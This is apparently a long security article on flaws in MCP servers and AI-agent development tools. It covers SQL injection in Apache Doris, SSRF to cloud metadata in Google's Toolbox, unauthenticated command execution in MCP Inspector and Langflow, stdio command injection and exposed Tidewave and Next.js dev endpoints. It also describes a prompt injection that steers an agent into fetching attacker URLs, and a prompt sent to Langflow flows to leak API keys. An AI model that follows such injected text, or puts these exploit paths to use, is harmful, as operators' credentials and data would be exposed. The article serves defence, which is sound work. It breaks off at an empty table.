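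Akamai calls the three cases representative of a broader problem, but three out of 300 is only 1%. Akamai also doesn't report how many of the others had lesser faults or how many alerts were false, so the review is more useful for its three cases than as evidence of how common such flaws are. Akamai partly blames the protocol, which leaves developers to decide how a server uses its credentials. Meiri, who leads an AI security research group at the company, argues that the July 2026 version of MCP gives developers more of that responsibility.

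### Apache Doris: a checked query and an unchecked name

Apache Doris is another database for fast analysis. Unlike mcp-pinot, its MCP server had a security layer, which verified the caller's token, assigned a clearance level from public to secret, and passed each query through a validator.

The internal function that ran queries took five inputs, among them the query itself and the name of a database. The validator checked the query but not the name, and the server then joined the two into one piece of SQL:

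```
check(query)
statement = text_containing(database_name) + query
run(statement)
```

A caller could therefore put SQL commands where the name belonged. This is SQL injection, in which a program runs part of the caller's input as its own commands. Akamai found that the validator also failed to check anything after the first part of the query.

The check ran before the statement was finished, so the database ran text that the check had not approved. Checking the finished statement would have covered both inputs. The usual defence against SQL injection is to send the caller's values to the database separately from the command. This doesn't work for a database name, because most databases accept only data values that way, so the server has to compare the name with a list of databases that the caller may use.

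Apache released a patch on 30 December 2025, about a month after Akamai's report. OSV's *CVE-2025-66335* (2026) gives the flaw a score of only 5.3, for a small leak of data and no changes, while Akamai says that an attacker could run any command on the database. The two assessments differ at least partly because injected SQL can do only what the server's account permits, and the official score seems to be based on an account that permits very little.

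A second flaw, CVE-2025-66336, was in the code that looks up metadata. According to Apache's *SQL injection leading the authentication bypass*, the server again put an unchecked database name into a query. It also ran the query without passing on the caller's authorization, so the validator had no record of what the caller was allowed to read. INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, rates this flaw's severity at 8.1 in *CVE-2025-66336* (2026), which is hard to reconcile with the first flaw's 5.3. Version 0.6.1 fixed both.

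### Alibaba RDS: a copy outside the database

Alibaba RDS runs MySQL, PostgreSQL and other databases for its customers. One component of its MCP server helps a language model write queries by finding descriptions of relevant tables. Its only tool, `get_table_struct`, searches a stored index and returns the entries closest in meaning to the caller's question. The component listened on all network interfaces (0.0.0.0) and required no login, so strangers could also search the index and learn the names and layouts of a company's tables.

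The descriptions were already in the index, so the tool could return them without querying the database, and database permissions couldn't protect them. The tool endpoint or the index had to check access instead. The same applies to any server that keeps search indexes, caches or reports made from protected data.

Akamai reported the flaw on 17 November 2025. Eight days later Alibaba declined to fix it, calling it "not applicable". Alibaba seems to have partly changed its mind, because OSV's *CVE-2026-9680* (2026) shows that it assigned the flaw a CVE number, with a score of 5.8. GCVE's *CVE-2026-9680* (2026) lists versions 1.8.0 to 3.1.2 as affected and reports no known exploitation as of 28 July.

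The scores for Pinot and Alibaba RDS are both based on an attacker with no account and no help from a user, and they differ only in the damage. Both servers were open by default, but one exposed table descriptions and the other exposed a whole database.

### Network position and cloud metadata

A caller can also use the server's network access through server-side request forgery (SSRF). If the bookshop's server has a tool that fetches any web address, a caller can use it to read a staff wiki that has no login because only the shop's own machines can connect to it.

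The most valuable internal target is often the cloud metadata service, usually at 169.254.169.254, which issues temporary keys to the owner's cloud account. It answers only requests from the machine itself and traditionally requires no other authentication. Some providers now also require a special header or a preliminary request, which blocks tools that can only fetch an address. A tool that lets the caller set headers and methods can still obtain the keys.

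An attacker doesn't need direct access to the tool. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) describes a tool meant to take a harmless input, such as an event number. The attacker gets the language model to supply a web address instead, and the tool fetches it. The attacker's text might be in a document or database record that the agent reads, so the call can come from an employee who has logged in properly.

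Attackers use SSRF against AI software. *Attackers Exploit Critical Flaw in MLflow* (Ahmed, 2026) reports attacks in August on MLflow, a platform for managing machine-learning work, through a flaw that can expose cloud credentials to callers without a login. MLflow is not an MCP server, and most of the evidence on MCP concerns flaws that researchers found before any known attack. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats, cites an estimate that up to 30% of tested servers are open to SSRF. The security company CloudSEK cites an analysis by BlueRock Security that puts the share at 36.7% of more than 7,000 servers. Both figures are second-hand and call for caution, because other automated scans have had a high rate of false alarms.

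### Five organizations that fixed the same type of flaw

By October 2026, five organizations had fixed SSRF in their separate MCP servers after reports from one independent researcher, Syed Anas Mohiuddin. The details below come from *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026), and for all but Google they rest largely on Mohiuddin's own account.

- Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases followed redirects without checking where they led.
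- JPMorgan Chase had a documentation server with two tools that fetched pages. One accepted only approved domains, while the other fetched any address.
- Weaviate, which makes a database for AI applications, let callers choose the address of a service that should always have been Google's. It now accepts only Google's hosts.
- DINUM, the French government's digital directorate, had a server for the national open-data platform that fetched addresses supplied from outside.
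- The city government of Tangerang in Indonesia fixed a flaw of the same type.

The JPMorgan case shows how the mistake can enter sound code. The bank's developers adapted their server from an Amazon project that never fetched addresses supplied by callers, and they introduced the flaw when they added a feature that did.

Google's flaw, CVE-2026-14540, is the best documented publicly. The operator sets the host that the tool may contact, and the caller supplies part of the path. NVD's *CVE-2026-14540* (2026) explains that a crafted path could make that host return a redirect to an internal address, which the Toolbox then followed. The severity score of 8.0 is based on an attack needing no special conditions, which seems a little high because the approved host must have a page that redirects visitors wherever they ask. MITRE's *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection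 in MCP Toolbox* (2026) credits Mohiuddin with the discovery and includes a US government assessment from 31 July that lists no exploitation. IONIX's *CVE-2026-14540* says the security company is tracking attempts but describes none.

In May, Mohiuddin argued that the problem was structural and predicted that teams that shared no code or owner would all produce it. In October, he wrote that the five fixes were the moment his argument "stopped being a guess". The fixes do show that unrelated teams make this mistake, but not how often, because he went looking for it and the number of servers without it is unknown. He also says that five US federal MCP servers, including one for veterans' claims, still have unresolved findings.

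His own technical account is *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), a draft he submitted in June to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards. Anyone can submit such a draft, and this one expired on 3 December. The draft attributes the flaws to a lack of binding security requirements in MCP. That is an overstatement, since MCP requires servers to check the Origin header, but no MCP transport rule would have stopped these tools from fetching internal addresses.

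A different tool in Google's Toolbox let callers use its credentials and its network connection in the same request. It fetched further pages of medical records from an address that the caller supplied, and it attached an access token whatever the destination, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-16481* (2026). An attacker could supply the address of their own machine and receive the token. Depending on the settings, the token belonged either to the user or to a service account with wider access. The flaw scored 8.4.

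### What each remedy would have stopped

The four remedies below protect different things, and none would have dealt with all five flaws in the table.

| Flaw | Read-only database account | The user's own credentials | No network access without a login | Limits on outgoing connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinot | Stops changes but not reading | Stops strangers | Stops strangers | No effect |
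| Doris, CVE-2025-66335 | Stops changes but not reading | Limits callers to their own rights | No effect if the login was already on | No effect |
| Alibaba RDS | No effect | Works only if the index checks them | Stops strangers | No effect |
| Google's redirects | No effect | No effect on internal services without a login | Stops strangers but not misled agents | Stops requests to blocked addresses |
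| Google's token leak | No effect | Limits the loss to one user's access | Stops strangers but not misled agents | Stops it if only approved hosts are reachable |

The last column has "no effect" for the first three because the data left in the server's ordinary replies.

### Read-only accounts and users' own credentials

A database administrator can create an account that may only read, and can usually restrict it further. In PostgreSQL, a common database program, an account for the bookshop's `look_up_order` could look like this:

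```
CREATE ROLE mcp_orders LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT (order_number, status, shipped_on)
    ON orders TO mcp_orders;
```

This account can read three columns of one table. The database applies the limit to the statement it runs, so a mistake like the one in Doris can't get around it. If somebody injected SQL into `look_up_order`, they couldn't change an order or read a customer's address through this account. Having the MCP server check that a query begins with `SELECT` is weaker, partly because in some databases such a query can call a function that changes data.

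The account can still read every customer's orders, and a slow enough query can tie up the database. Tools that write can't use this account, so a Pinot operator who wanted agents to change schemas would need a second one, preferably behind a separate server with fewer callers.

Using each person's own credentials also limits what callers can read. The MCP server obtains a token or database login for the caller, and the database applies that person's rights. A stranger has no database rights, and a clerk who finds an injection flaw gains little. Alibaba Cloud advertises a different MCP server that can set permissions by database, table, column and row while keeping passwords in a central store.

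Individual credentials suit employees better than shoppers. The bookshop's customers have accounts on its website but not in its database, so the MCP server would still connect with one shared account and add each customer's number to the query. Even with individual credentials, a misled agent can do anything its user is allowed to do. The backend must also check that each token was meant for it. The security company Bishop Fox built a training exercise around an interface that accepts a valid token without this check and returns data the user isn't entitled to see.

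### Refusing to start without a login

StarTree's repair made the unsafe combination impossible to start by accident. In outline:

```
if the server uses HTTP
    and the address is not local
    and OAuth is off:
        refuse to start
```

This fails closed, so the operator gets an error before anything is exposed and has to choose between requiring a login and using a local address. The MCP server from the security company Zscaler has a similar default for encryption. Zscaler's *TLS and Hardening* explains that the server rejects unencrypted HTTP on any address that isn't local.

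Google chose a gentler method for its Toolbox. Tenable's *CVE-2026-11624* describes two settings that restrict which hosts and websites a request may name, as a defence against DNS rebinding. Both accept everything by default, and the server prints a warning when it starts. Google reasonably wanted to avoid breaking existing installations, but many servers start automatically, and a warning in a log is easy to miss. Because the server can rewrite a database, a failed upgrade seems less harmful than leaving it open to attack.

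A startup rule checks the server's settings, not who can reach it. If mcp-pinot listens on 127.0.0.1 and a proxy on the same machine forwards outside traffic to it, the server passes the check even though its tools are public. *CVE-2026-49257*, an article by the head of Permit.io, adds that hostile web pages and malware can attack local servers too. It recommends checking at startup that the server can verify tokens and load its permission rules, then checking on each call whether the caller may use the tool and what they may do in the database. With OAuth alone, every logged-in user of mcp-pinot would share the same service account. Permit.io sells a gateway for these checks, but the advice doesn't depend on it.

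### Restricting outgoing connections

A filter meant to block internal addresses can miss some of them. GitLab's *CVE-2026-33060* (2026) describes an MCP server for open-data portals that would contact any address a caller gave it, including metadata services, which it had no reason to contact. Its developer added a filter, but OSV's *CVE-2026-53509* reports that the filter checked only the text of the hostname, so a caller could get past it by using another name for the same machine. Version 0.4.106 fixed this.

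An attacker can also defeat a filter with DNS rebinding, in which the attacker's domain resolves to a public address during the check and to an internal one a moment later. Syed therefore recommends checking the IP address when connecting, and either ignoring redirects or repeating the check for each one. According to IONIX, Google's version 1.5.0, released on 18 June, added protection against rebinding, along with lists of allowed and blocked address ranges.

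The operator can also restrict the program's connections in the firewall or the container's settings, so that a mistake in the code does less harm. Blocking internal addresses would have contained Google's redirects but not its token leak, because the attacker's machine was on the public internet. A list of approved destinations deals with both problems and works well for a server that contacts one database and two known services. A tool meant to read any page on the web can't use such a list, so it should run on a separate machine with no cloud role and no route to internal systems.

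An approved destination can hold things the caller shouldn't reach. Secure ISS, a security company, describes another flaw in Google's Toolbox, which Google fixed in version 1.3.0. When an operator had limited a tool to one part of a site, a caller could use a crafted path to reach other parts of the same host, including administrators' pages. The Toolbox sent its own credentials with the request. A firewall would have allowed the connection because the host was on the list of approved destinations.

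## MCP Inspector and Langflow: development tools that trusted anyone who could reach them

A stranger who reached Apache Pinot's MCP server could use its database account's permissions. Tools for building and testing agents can give a stranger more access, because they are designed to start programs and run code on request. Programmers need these functions to start the MCP servers they are testing and to try out new code for the agents they are building.

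A program started this way normally has the same rights as the tool that started it, so it can read the tool's files and stored keys and connect to the same systems. Suppose the bookshop's programmer runs such a tool on a machine that also has the database administrator's password in a file. A stranger could start a program that reads the password, so the read-only account behind `look_up_order` would protect very little.

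MCP Inspector and Langflow have to run code to be useful, so their safety depends mostly on who can send them requests. By default, both accepted requests without checking who had sent them.

### The page and the proxy in MCP Inspector

MCP Inspector is Anthropic's official program for testing MCP servers. Programmers use its browser page to list and call a server's tools. Its proxy, a small server, passes messages between the page and the MCP server under test. A browser page can't start programs, so when the MCP server uses stdio, the page sends the proxy the command to run.

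Lumelsky (2025), in *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector*, explains that versions before 0.14.1 had no authentication between the two parts, so the proxy ran commands for anyone who could send it a request. Some programmers may not have known it was running, because the `mcp dev` command in the official Python quickstart launches Inspector automatically.

NVD's *CVE-2025-49596 Detail* (2025) gives the flaw a score of 9.4 and classifies it as missing authentication for a critical function, the same category as nginx-ui's flaw. The score is for an attack that requires a user to do something ordinary, such as opening a web page. An attacker who can reach the proxy directly doesn't need the user, and without that requirement the same calculation gives 10.0.

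### Two routes to the proxy

If the proxy listened on an address that outsiders could reach, anyone could send it a command. Lumelsky, of the security company Oligo Security, reports that Inspector proxies were open to the internet and easy to recognize by their distinctive replies, but he does not say how many there were. The number would probably have varied with the time of the scan, since programmers tend to start Inspector for a test and close it afterwards.

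The other route worked even when the proxy listened only on the programmer's own machine. When the programmer opened a malicious website, a script on the page made the browser send a request to the proxy on port 6277. A firewall between the machine and the internet would not have blocked this request, because it never left the machine.

The same-origin policy, the browser rule against this kind of interference, mainly stops one website from reading another's replies. A page can still send many simple requests to other sites, which is how it displays images hosted elsewhere. The attacker didn't need a reply from Inspector, because the proxy ran the command when the request arrived.

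Oligo Security's researchers sent the request to 0.0.0.0, an address that many operating systems treat as the machine itself when a program connects to it. Browser makers had been working on restrictions to keep public websites away from private addresses, but those restrictions didn't block 0.0.0.0. Lumelsky describes this as a 19-year-old weakness that Chromium and Firefox still had in 2025. The researchers also made the attack work with DNS rebinding, in which the attacker changes their domain name to point to the victim's machine.

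### The session token and header checks in version 0.14.1

Anthropic changed the proxy to require a session token, a secret value that Inspector's own page sends with each request. A malicious website can still make the browser send a request, but that request lacks the token, so the proxy rejects it. Jupyter, a program for running code in notebooks, uses a similar method.

Version 0.14.1 also checks the Host header, which contains the hostname in the requested URL, and the Origin header, which identifies the website that triggered the request. The table shows how each check affects the attacks, assuming the proxy accepts only local names.

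| Attack | Session token | Host check | Origin check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's script contacts an exposed proxy | Stops it | No effect, because the script can write any name | No effect, for the same reason |
| A website sends a request to 0.0.0.0 | Stops it | Stops it if 0.0.0.0 is not an accepted name | Stops it if the browser includes the header |
| A website uses DNS rebinding | Stops it | Stops it, because the header contains the attacker's domain | Stops it if the browser includes the header |

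Lumelsky writes that checking Origin removes the browser attacks completely, which slightly overstates what the check does alone. Browsers omit the Origin header from some simple requests, and the token covers those.

MCP's transport rules had required servers to check the Origin header since November 2024, but Anthropic's own testing tool lacked the check until this release. Although the tool's proxy is a bridge to MCP servers rather than an ordinary MCP server, it faced the same danger. One researcher reported the flaw on 26 March 2025, and Oligo Security reported it on 18 April. The public record followed on 13 June.

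Programmers may have more than one copy of Inspector, because some projects install their own alongside the one for the whole machine. Updating one leaves the others vulnerable.

### Langflow's automatic login

Langflow is an open-source program for building AI agents and workflows. Users connect blocks called components into a flow, and a component can contain Python code the user wrote. Langflow can also offer flows as MCP tools, so that an assistant in another application can run them. IBM receives reports of flaws in Langflow and publishes the advisories.

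Through version 1.12.8, Langflow by default logged every visitor in as the superuser, an account with full administrative rights, without asking for a password. This is convenient when one person runs it on a laptop, but an operator who put Langflow on a public server without changing the setting gave those rights to anyone who could reach it. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) quotes the setting's description in the code: it "bypasses authentication and should only be used in development environments".

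Langflow had an endpoint that issued a superuser token to anyone who requested one. IBM's 2 July *Security Bulletin* (2026) reports that these tokens were valid for 365 days. The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-9103, with a severity score of 9.8.

Websites could also steal the token. Unlike the attack on Inspector, this theft required reading a reply, which the same-origin policy normally prevents. Servers can allow exceptions through cross-origin resource sharing (CORS), and Langflow's default settings allowed one for every website. If an employee opened a hostile page, its owner could therefore get the token for a Langflow server inside the company network. To use the token, the attacker would still need a way to reach that server, perhaps through the same browser.

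### Repairs that left automatic login in place

Automatic login had already undone an earlier fix. In 2025 attackers exploited CVE-2025-3248, a flaw in the endpoint where Langflow validates users' Python code, which ran code from callers who had not logged in. By 2026 the endpoint required a login, but IBM (2026) describes how an attacker could get a superuser token through automatic login and use it there. The login requirement therefore gave default installations almost no protection. The combination of automatic login and this endpoint became CVE-2026-9198, which CISA added to its list of exploited flaws in August.

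IBM named version 1.10.1 as the fix for both July flaws. On 28 October, it published CVE-2026-93680, another authentication flaw with a score of 9.8, which affected every release from 1.0.0 through 1.12.8. *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) reports that the earlier repairs had shortened the life of the tokens but still let anonymous callers obtain one. A shorter life helps if a token leaks through an old log, but it doesn't stop an anonymous caller from requesting a new one.

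Even after an operator disabled automatic login, Langflow could keep an administrator account with a publicly known password. *Hardcoded Langflow Default Superuser Vulnerability*, an advisory from the security company Horizon3.ai, explains that Langflow 1.10.1 and earlier created this superuser account with the same default password on every installation. Langflow was supposed to remove the account when automatic login was disabled, but kept it if anyone had ever signed in with it, and automatic login recorded such a sign-in during normal use.

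Langflow's MCP endpoints had separate faults in their own access checks. IBM's *Security Bulletin* on the streamable MCP endpoint describes a flaw that let strangers run tools with superuser rights in projects meant to require OAuth. IBM's *Security Bulletin* of 21 August describes a similar result from a different mistake. Each project's login method was set to "none" by default. When a component called MCP Composer was on, Langflow should still have required an API key for these projects, but "none" was missing from the list of settings that triggered the check. Langflow therefore treated callers without credentials as the superuser. IBM attributed the flaw to an incomplete earlier fix and named 1.11.2 as the corrected version.

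That mistake would have done less damage if Langflow had given anonymous callers an account with no rights. A public flow may need to accept requests without a login, but there is hardly ever a reason to treat their senders as administrators.

Langflow turned automatic login off by default in version 1.13.0, released on 22 October, sixteen weeks after IBM's July bulletin. The delay may have been because people who had always used automatic login might not have had a working password, so the new default could lock them out of their flows. Under the upgrade instructions, users should prepare the account for password login first and should not reinstall Langflow to get back in, because reinstalling can permanently delete their work.

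Version 1.12.8 came out on the same day and still had the flaws, so owners who installed only the newest 1.12 release remained vulnerable. IBM offered no workaround. The Hacker News reports that IBM did not say whether servers with automatic login turned off were safe, which is another reason to upgrade them.

### How the code-execution flaw relates to MCP

The October bulletin also contained CVE-2026-110186, which let a caller without an account run code on the server and also scored 9.8. The Hacker News quotes IBM's phrase "unauthenticated remote code execution exploitable through model context protocol tool enumeration", which almost certainly refers to this flaw. Tool enumeration means asking for the list of tools, which should be harmless.

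According to Trent, a stranger can get a superuser session through automatic login, connect to Langflow's MCP address and find the tools for creating and running flows. The stranger then puts Python code in a component and has Langflow run it. In this account, MCP makes the tools easy to find and use, but the attack depends on the superuser session.

IBM's wording would also fit another attack. Langflow can connect to other MCP servers as well as offer tools itself. It has to start a stdio server before it can list that server's tools, so an attacker who controlled the server's settings could run a command by making Langflow list them. Trent's version is more likely, because IBM classes this flaw as improper control of generated code, whereas in July it classed a flaw in the command field of MCP server settings as command injection.

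Metasploit, a collection of tools for checking and exploiting flaws, includes a public testing program that demonstrates only the first part. The program connects to Langflow's MCP address without credentials and lists the tools, but runs no code. Its author tested it on version 1.8.4 with automatic login on and reports that versions 1.5.0 through 1.11.4 are affected, a narrower range than IBM's.

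### What attackers took from Langflow servers

By 30 October, CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities included six Langflow flaws, but neither of the two critical October ones. Attackers had reason to return to Langflow because a flow often contains the keys it uses for language models, cloud accounts and databases.

One of the six, CVE-2026-33017, affected an endpoint that Langflow deliberately leaves open so that visitors can run a published flow without an account. The endpoint also accepted an optional replacement for the flow, including Python code, and ran it on the server. According to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaw CVE-2026-33017 Triggers Attacks within 20 Hours of Disclosure* (2026), the security company Sysdig saw the first attempts within 20 hours of the advisory in March. No one had published a working exploit by then, and attackers had built one from the advisory's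 description.

Aviral Srivastava, who reported that flaw, argued that requiring a login would break public flows. The better fix was to remove the option to send a replacement flow, so visitors could run the stored flow but not change it. A bookshop with a public chatbot could then let customers ask questions without letting them edit the program that answers.

In June, Sysdig watched one operator use this code-execution flaw together with CVE-2026-55255, which let a logged-in user run somebody else's flow. Help Net Security's *Attackers using Langflow flaw for credential harvesting (CVE-2026-55255)* (2026) reports that the operator sent other people's flows a prompt asking them to leak their API keys. The operator made only two requests using CVE-2026-55255 and put far more effort into running code. On a server with one owner, code execution already gives an attacker everything CVE-2026-55255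 could. But on a hosted service that keeps each customer's code in a separate environment, running another customer's flow can cross a boundary that code execution alone does not.

Cornelißen (2026), in *Langflow*, advises owners of servers that were open to the internet to treat every stored key as stolen and replace it.

### Commands in stdio settings

An application that connects to a stdio server needs to know how to start it. For a local version of the bookshop's server, the settings might be:

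```
{
  "command": "python",
  "args": ["order_server.py"]
}
```

The application passes these settings to an MCP library, which starts the program. On a laptop, the person who writes the settings usually owns the machine. But many web applications have a form where users can add their own MCP servers. A command entered there, which may come from a stranger, runs on the application's server with access to the operator's files and keys.

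The library must start a command before it can check whether the command is an MCP server. If somebody enters a command that deletes files, the files are gone by the time the MCP handshake fails and the user sees an error.

Langflow had this problem too. IBM's *Security Bulletin* of 31 July lists a flaw in how Langflow validated the command field of MCP server settings. Another flaw let a caller write server settings into the configuration of a programming application on the same machine, and that application might later start the command. IBM scored these flaws on the assumption that the attacker has an account, but on a server with automatic login, every visitor had one.

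### OX Security's case against the official libraries

In April 2026 the security company OX Security argued that this danger came from the design of MCP's official libraries rather than from carelessly written applications. Its *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* calls it an architectural decision, and the company's technical article says the libraries in every programming language turn settings directly into a running command. The research began with GPT Researcher, an AI program that let developers configure a custom stdio server. OX Security then found the same weakness in other products and sent their developers more than 30 reports.

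The best argument for OX Security's position is that one change in the libraries could protect applications whose developers have never thought about the problem. A programmer may add a settings form for connecting to a server without realizing that it lets users run commands. If unrelated teams keep making the same mistake with a library, its designers have a reason to make that mistake harder to make. For instance, the library could block any command that the developer hasn't approved in the application's code.

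Anthropic's best argument is that a stdio server is a program, so a library for using stdio servers has to start programs. Programming languages have general functions for starting programs, and few people would call them flawed because an application passed them a stranger's text. Only the application can distinguish a command from its owner from one submitted through a web form, because the library receives the same text either way. According to *Anthropic MCP STDIO RCE*, a page by the security vendor PolicyLayer, Anthropic called the behaviour a secure default and said that developers must sanitize the input. Anthropic left the libraries unchanged, while several applications fixed their own code.

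A filter in the library would also be hard to write. Ordinary MCP servers need commands such as `python` and `docker`, and either can do great damage with the wrong arguments. One of Langflow's July flaws arose because it tried to block dangerous arguments to Docker, which runs software in containers, but missed some that gave access to the host's files. Another came from an incomplete list of forbidden inputs. A general filter in the official libraries could fail in the same way while leading developers to think they no longer need their own checks.

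### What the exposed applications settle

Tests on live services show the danger is real outside the laboratory. In ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, OX Security's researchers report that they ran commands on six official services of companies with paying customers. Their work also led to ten CVE numbers. Criminals had exploited the same type of flaw in LiteLLM's test feature for MCP servers. These cases show that telling developers to control the input has not been enough.

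These cases do not establish that a filter in the libraries was the missing protection. The applications knew that the settings came from users, and their developers could close the hole without waiting for Anthropic. They also had better options than filtering, such as removing stdio from the web version or letting users choose only from commands that the operator had written:

```
servers = {
    "orders": ["python", "order_server.py"],
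    "stock":  ["python", "stock_server.py"]
}

start(servers[user_choice])
```

Here the user supplies a name, and an unknown name produces an error. No text from the user becomes part of a command.

MCP Inspector partly supports both sides. Anthropic fixed it by restricting who could send commands and left the way it launched programs unchanged, which is consistent with the company's later position. But Anthropic created the protocol, and its own programmers had also let untrusted requests reach Inspector's launcher, so it seems optimistic to expect every other developer to avoid the same mistake.

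OX Security's largest numbers are weaker evidence of this than the live tests, because many programs use an MCP library without accepting commands from strangers. A server that offers the bookshop's `look_up_order`, for example, doesn't need to start other programs at a caller's request. OX Security cites more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable servers, while PolicyLayer attributes to it a count of just over 7,000 publicly accessible servers.

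As a sensible compromise, the libraries could launch only commands the developer has listed, with an explicit option to allow any command. Desktop applications and testing tools could turn that option on, but most web applications would have no reason to. This change would not protect a testing tool that someone leaves open to strangers, so such tools still need a login or should stay out of production builds.

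## Tidewave and Next.js: keeping development endpoints out of production

MCP Inspector is a separate program, so an operator can keep it off a public server by not starting it there. Tidewave and Next.js, however, put an MCP endpoint inside the website that the programmer is building. Tidewave is Dashbit's add-on for sites written with Phoenix (an Elixir framework) or Ruby on Rails. Next.js, a widely used JavaScript framework, has had a built-in endpoint since version 16. The programmer's copy of the site and the public copy come from the same source code, but only the programmer's copy should accept requests from agents.

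### Why coding agents get an endpoint inside the application

A coding agent can read a project's files but usually can't see what happens in the programmer's browser. *Building Next.js for an agentic future* (Liu, 2026) describes how this caused problems around the release of Next.js 16 in October 2025. When programmers saw an error on a page and told the agent to fix it, the agent requested the page's HTML and found nothing wrong, because the failure had happened in the browser.

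The Next.js team first built a chat agent that ran in the browser. Most programmers already had a general coding agent, so the team dropped its own and let those agents query the development server. Next.js puts the endpoint at `/_next/mcp`. The helper package `next-devtools-mcp` runs on the programmer's machine, finds the running servers and passes calls to them.

Tidewave's tools are more powerful.

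| Task | Tidewave | Next.js |
|---|---|---|
| Find errors | Reads the server's log | Reports build and browser errors, with the lines of source code involved |
| Read logs | Returns log entries | Returns the path of the log file |
| List the site's routes | No tool | `get_routes` |
| Check that code compiles | No separate tool | `get_compilation_issues`, `compile_route` |
| Run code inside the application | `project_eval` | No tool |
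| Query the database | `execute_sql_query` | No tool |

A stranger who could call the Next.js tools would get a map of the site and some details of its code. The log tool returns the log file's path, so an agent on the same machine could open the file, but a remote caller would learn only its location.

With `project_eval`, a stranger could run any code the application's own account can run. The database tool adds little to that, since the code could query the database itself. Dashbit offers `project_eval` so that an agent can call a function and see the result instead of guessing. Tidewave leaves out a route list because an agent learns more from the source files. Tidewave's *Security* puts the package in the same class as a web console and says nobody should enable it in production.

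### Leaving the package and the route out of the build

For Phoenix, Tidewave gives programmers two pieces of code. The first goes in the list of packages, and the second in the file that sets up the website's request handling:

```
{:tidewave, "~> 0.6", only: :dev}

if Mix.env() == :dev do
  plug Tidewave
end
```

Because of `only: :dev`, Elixir's build tool, Mix, leaves the package out of a production build. Elixir evaluates the `if` while compiling, so a production build doesn't contain the route either, and no setting on the live server can add it.

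Tidewave's older instructions used the condition `Code.ensure_loaded?(Tidewave)`, which tests whether the package is present. If a programmer forgot `only: :dev`, the production build would include the package, so the condition would be true and the route would appear. The current condition tests the environment instead, so it keeps the route out of production even after that mistake.

Rails has no compile step of this kind. It assembles the application when it starts, from the packages listed for the current environment, so one line in the package list does both jobs:

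```
gem "tidewave", group: :development
```

A programmer who leaves off the group makes Tidewave part of the production site as well.

The `/_next/mcp` endpoint is part of Next.js itself, so programmers can't exclude it by leaving out a package. Removing `next-devtools-mcp` doesn't close the endpoint either, because other programs can call it directly. Whether a site has the endpoint depends on which command starts it. `next dev` runs the development server with the endpoint, while `next start` serves the production build created by `next build`, without the endpoint.

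According to Next.js' *next CLI*, running `next` without a subcommand is the same as running `next dev`. A deployment script that accidentally omits `start` would therefore launch the development server, and the pages would still load.

### Refusing to start

Tidewave for Rails raises an error in any environment where code reloading is off. Code reloading lets the server pick up edited files without a restart, which is useful during development, but live sites normally turn it off. So if somebody forgets to put Tidewave in the development group, the production site fails to start instead of starting with `project_eval` available.

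An early version of Tidewave raised the error only in a production environment. Many teams also have a staging environment, a copy of the service for final testing that may be on the internet and hold realistic data. The early check might have let Tidewave start in staging, but the current check should prevent that as long as reloading is turned off there.

Rails programmers faced this problem long before coding agents. Since 2014, new Rails projects have included Web Console, which adds a Ruby prompt to the error page in the browser. It has the same purpose as `project_eval`, except that a person types the code. Web Console's *railtie.rb*, which runs at startup, aborts in any environment except development, with a message that activating the console there "is usually a mistake". To use it elsewhere, an owner has to set `development_only` to false.

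Refusing to start can take a site offline because of one misplaced line. Many hosting platforms start the new version before stopping the old one, so the old site would stay up. A small shop that restarts its only server would be offline until somebody fixed the line, but that is still much better than letting every visitor run Ruby code on the server.

The Phoenix instructions and the Next.js guide don't describe a startup check. Phoenix and Next.js have less need for one because their production builds shouldn't include the endpoint. Even the Rails check can't help if the live site runs in development mode, because that mode turns code reloading on.

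### Local addresses and browser origins

The next protections matter when a development server is running and somebody else tries to reach it.

A new Phoenix project listens on 127.0.0.1 during development, and most frameworks have a similar restriction, according to Tidewave. Next.js is an exception because `next dev` listens on 0.0.0.0 by default. This lets a programmer open the site on a phone, but it should also let anyone on the same office or café network connect unless a firewall blocks them. The guide to `/_next/mcp` doesn't mention a login or a check of the caller's address. Starting the server with `next dev -H 127.0.0.1` keeps out other machines, including the programmer's phone.

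Tidewave checks the source address of each connection and refuses any from another machine, even if the framework accepts outside connections. Tidewave's *Class*, a page of source code from an earlier Rails version, shows this single check running before every request to an address that begins with `/tidewave`, which avoids a gap like nginx-ui's.

The page also shows the message a refused caller gets, which includes the setting that turns the check off, `allow_remote_access`. This is helpful, but a programmer in a hurry may well paste the setting in. The early Rails version had a narrower option, a list of allowed addresses, that let a programmer admit a single machine. The current Rails instructions list only the yes-or-no setting.

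A hostile website can still send requests from the programmer's machine through their browser, as it could with MCP Inspector. Tidewave's MCP endpoint refuses any request that has an Origin header unless the request includes a signed token. Coding agents aren't browsers and don't need to send that header, so this is simpler and safer than keeping a list of trusted websites. The earlier Rails code relied on Rails' Host header check, which stops DNS rebinding but would allow a request that a website sends directly to `localhost`, because the hostname is correct.

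Next.js took longer to reach a safe default. *CVE-2025-48068* (Brown) describes how a malicious website could connect to a running development server and extract source code. On 6 March 2025, *Add handling of origin in dev mode* (ijjk, 2025) added a check that blocked requests from other websites. By 24 March, ztanner (2025) had made the check optional, with a plan to turn it on for everyone in a later major version. This change closed three issue reports, so the check had probably broken setups that people relied on.

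A year later the check was still optional. NVD's *CVE-2026-27977*, published in March 2026, says that projects without their own list of allowed origins accepted connections from any website. In versions 16.0.1 to 16.1.6, even projects with a list let through requests whose origin was "null", a value browsers send from some isolated pages. Next.js's *allowedDevOrigins*, updated on 26 August 2026, says the server now blocks requests from other websites by default.

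Both flaws were rated low severity, and the second was in the channel that updates the page when a file changes, not in the MCP endpoint. They matter here because the same kind of check protects the other development addresses. The check compares only hostnames, so a page served by another program on a different `localhost` port passes.

### How outsiders get past these protections

The table lists four ordinary situations in which strangers can reach a development endpoint. The last column shows which points the tools' makers document and which are inferred.

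| Situation | What no longer protects the endpoint | Basis |
|---|---|---|
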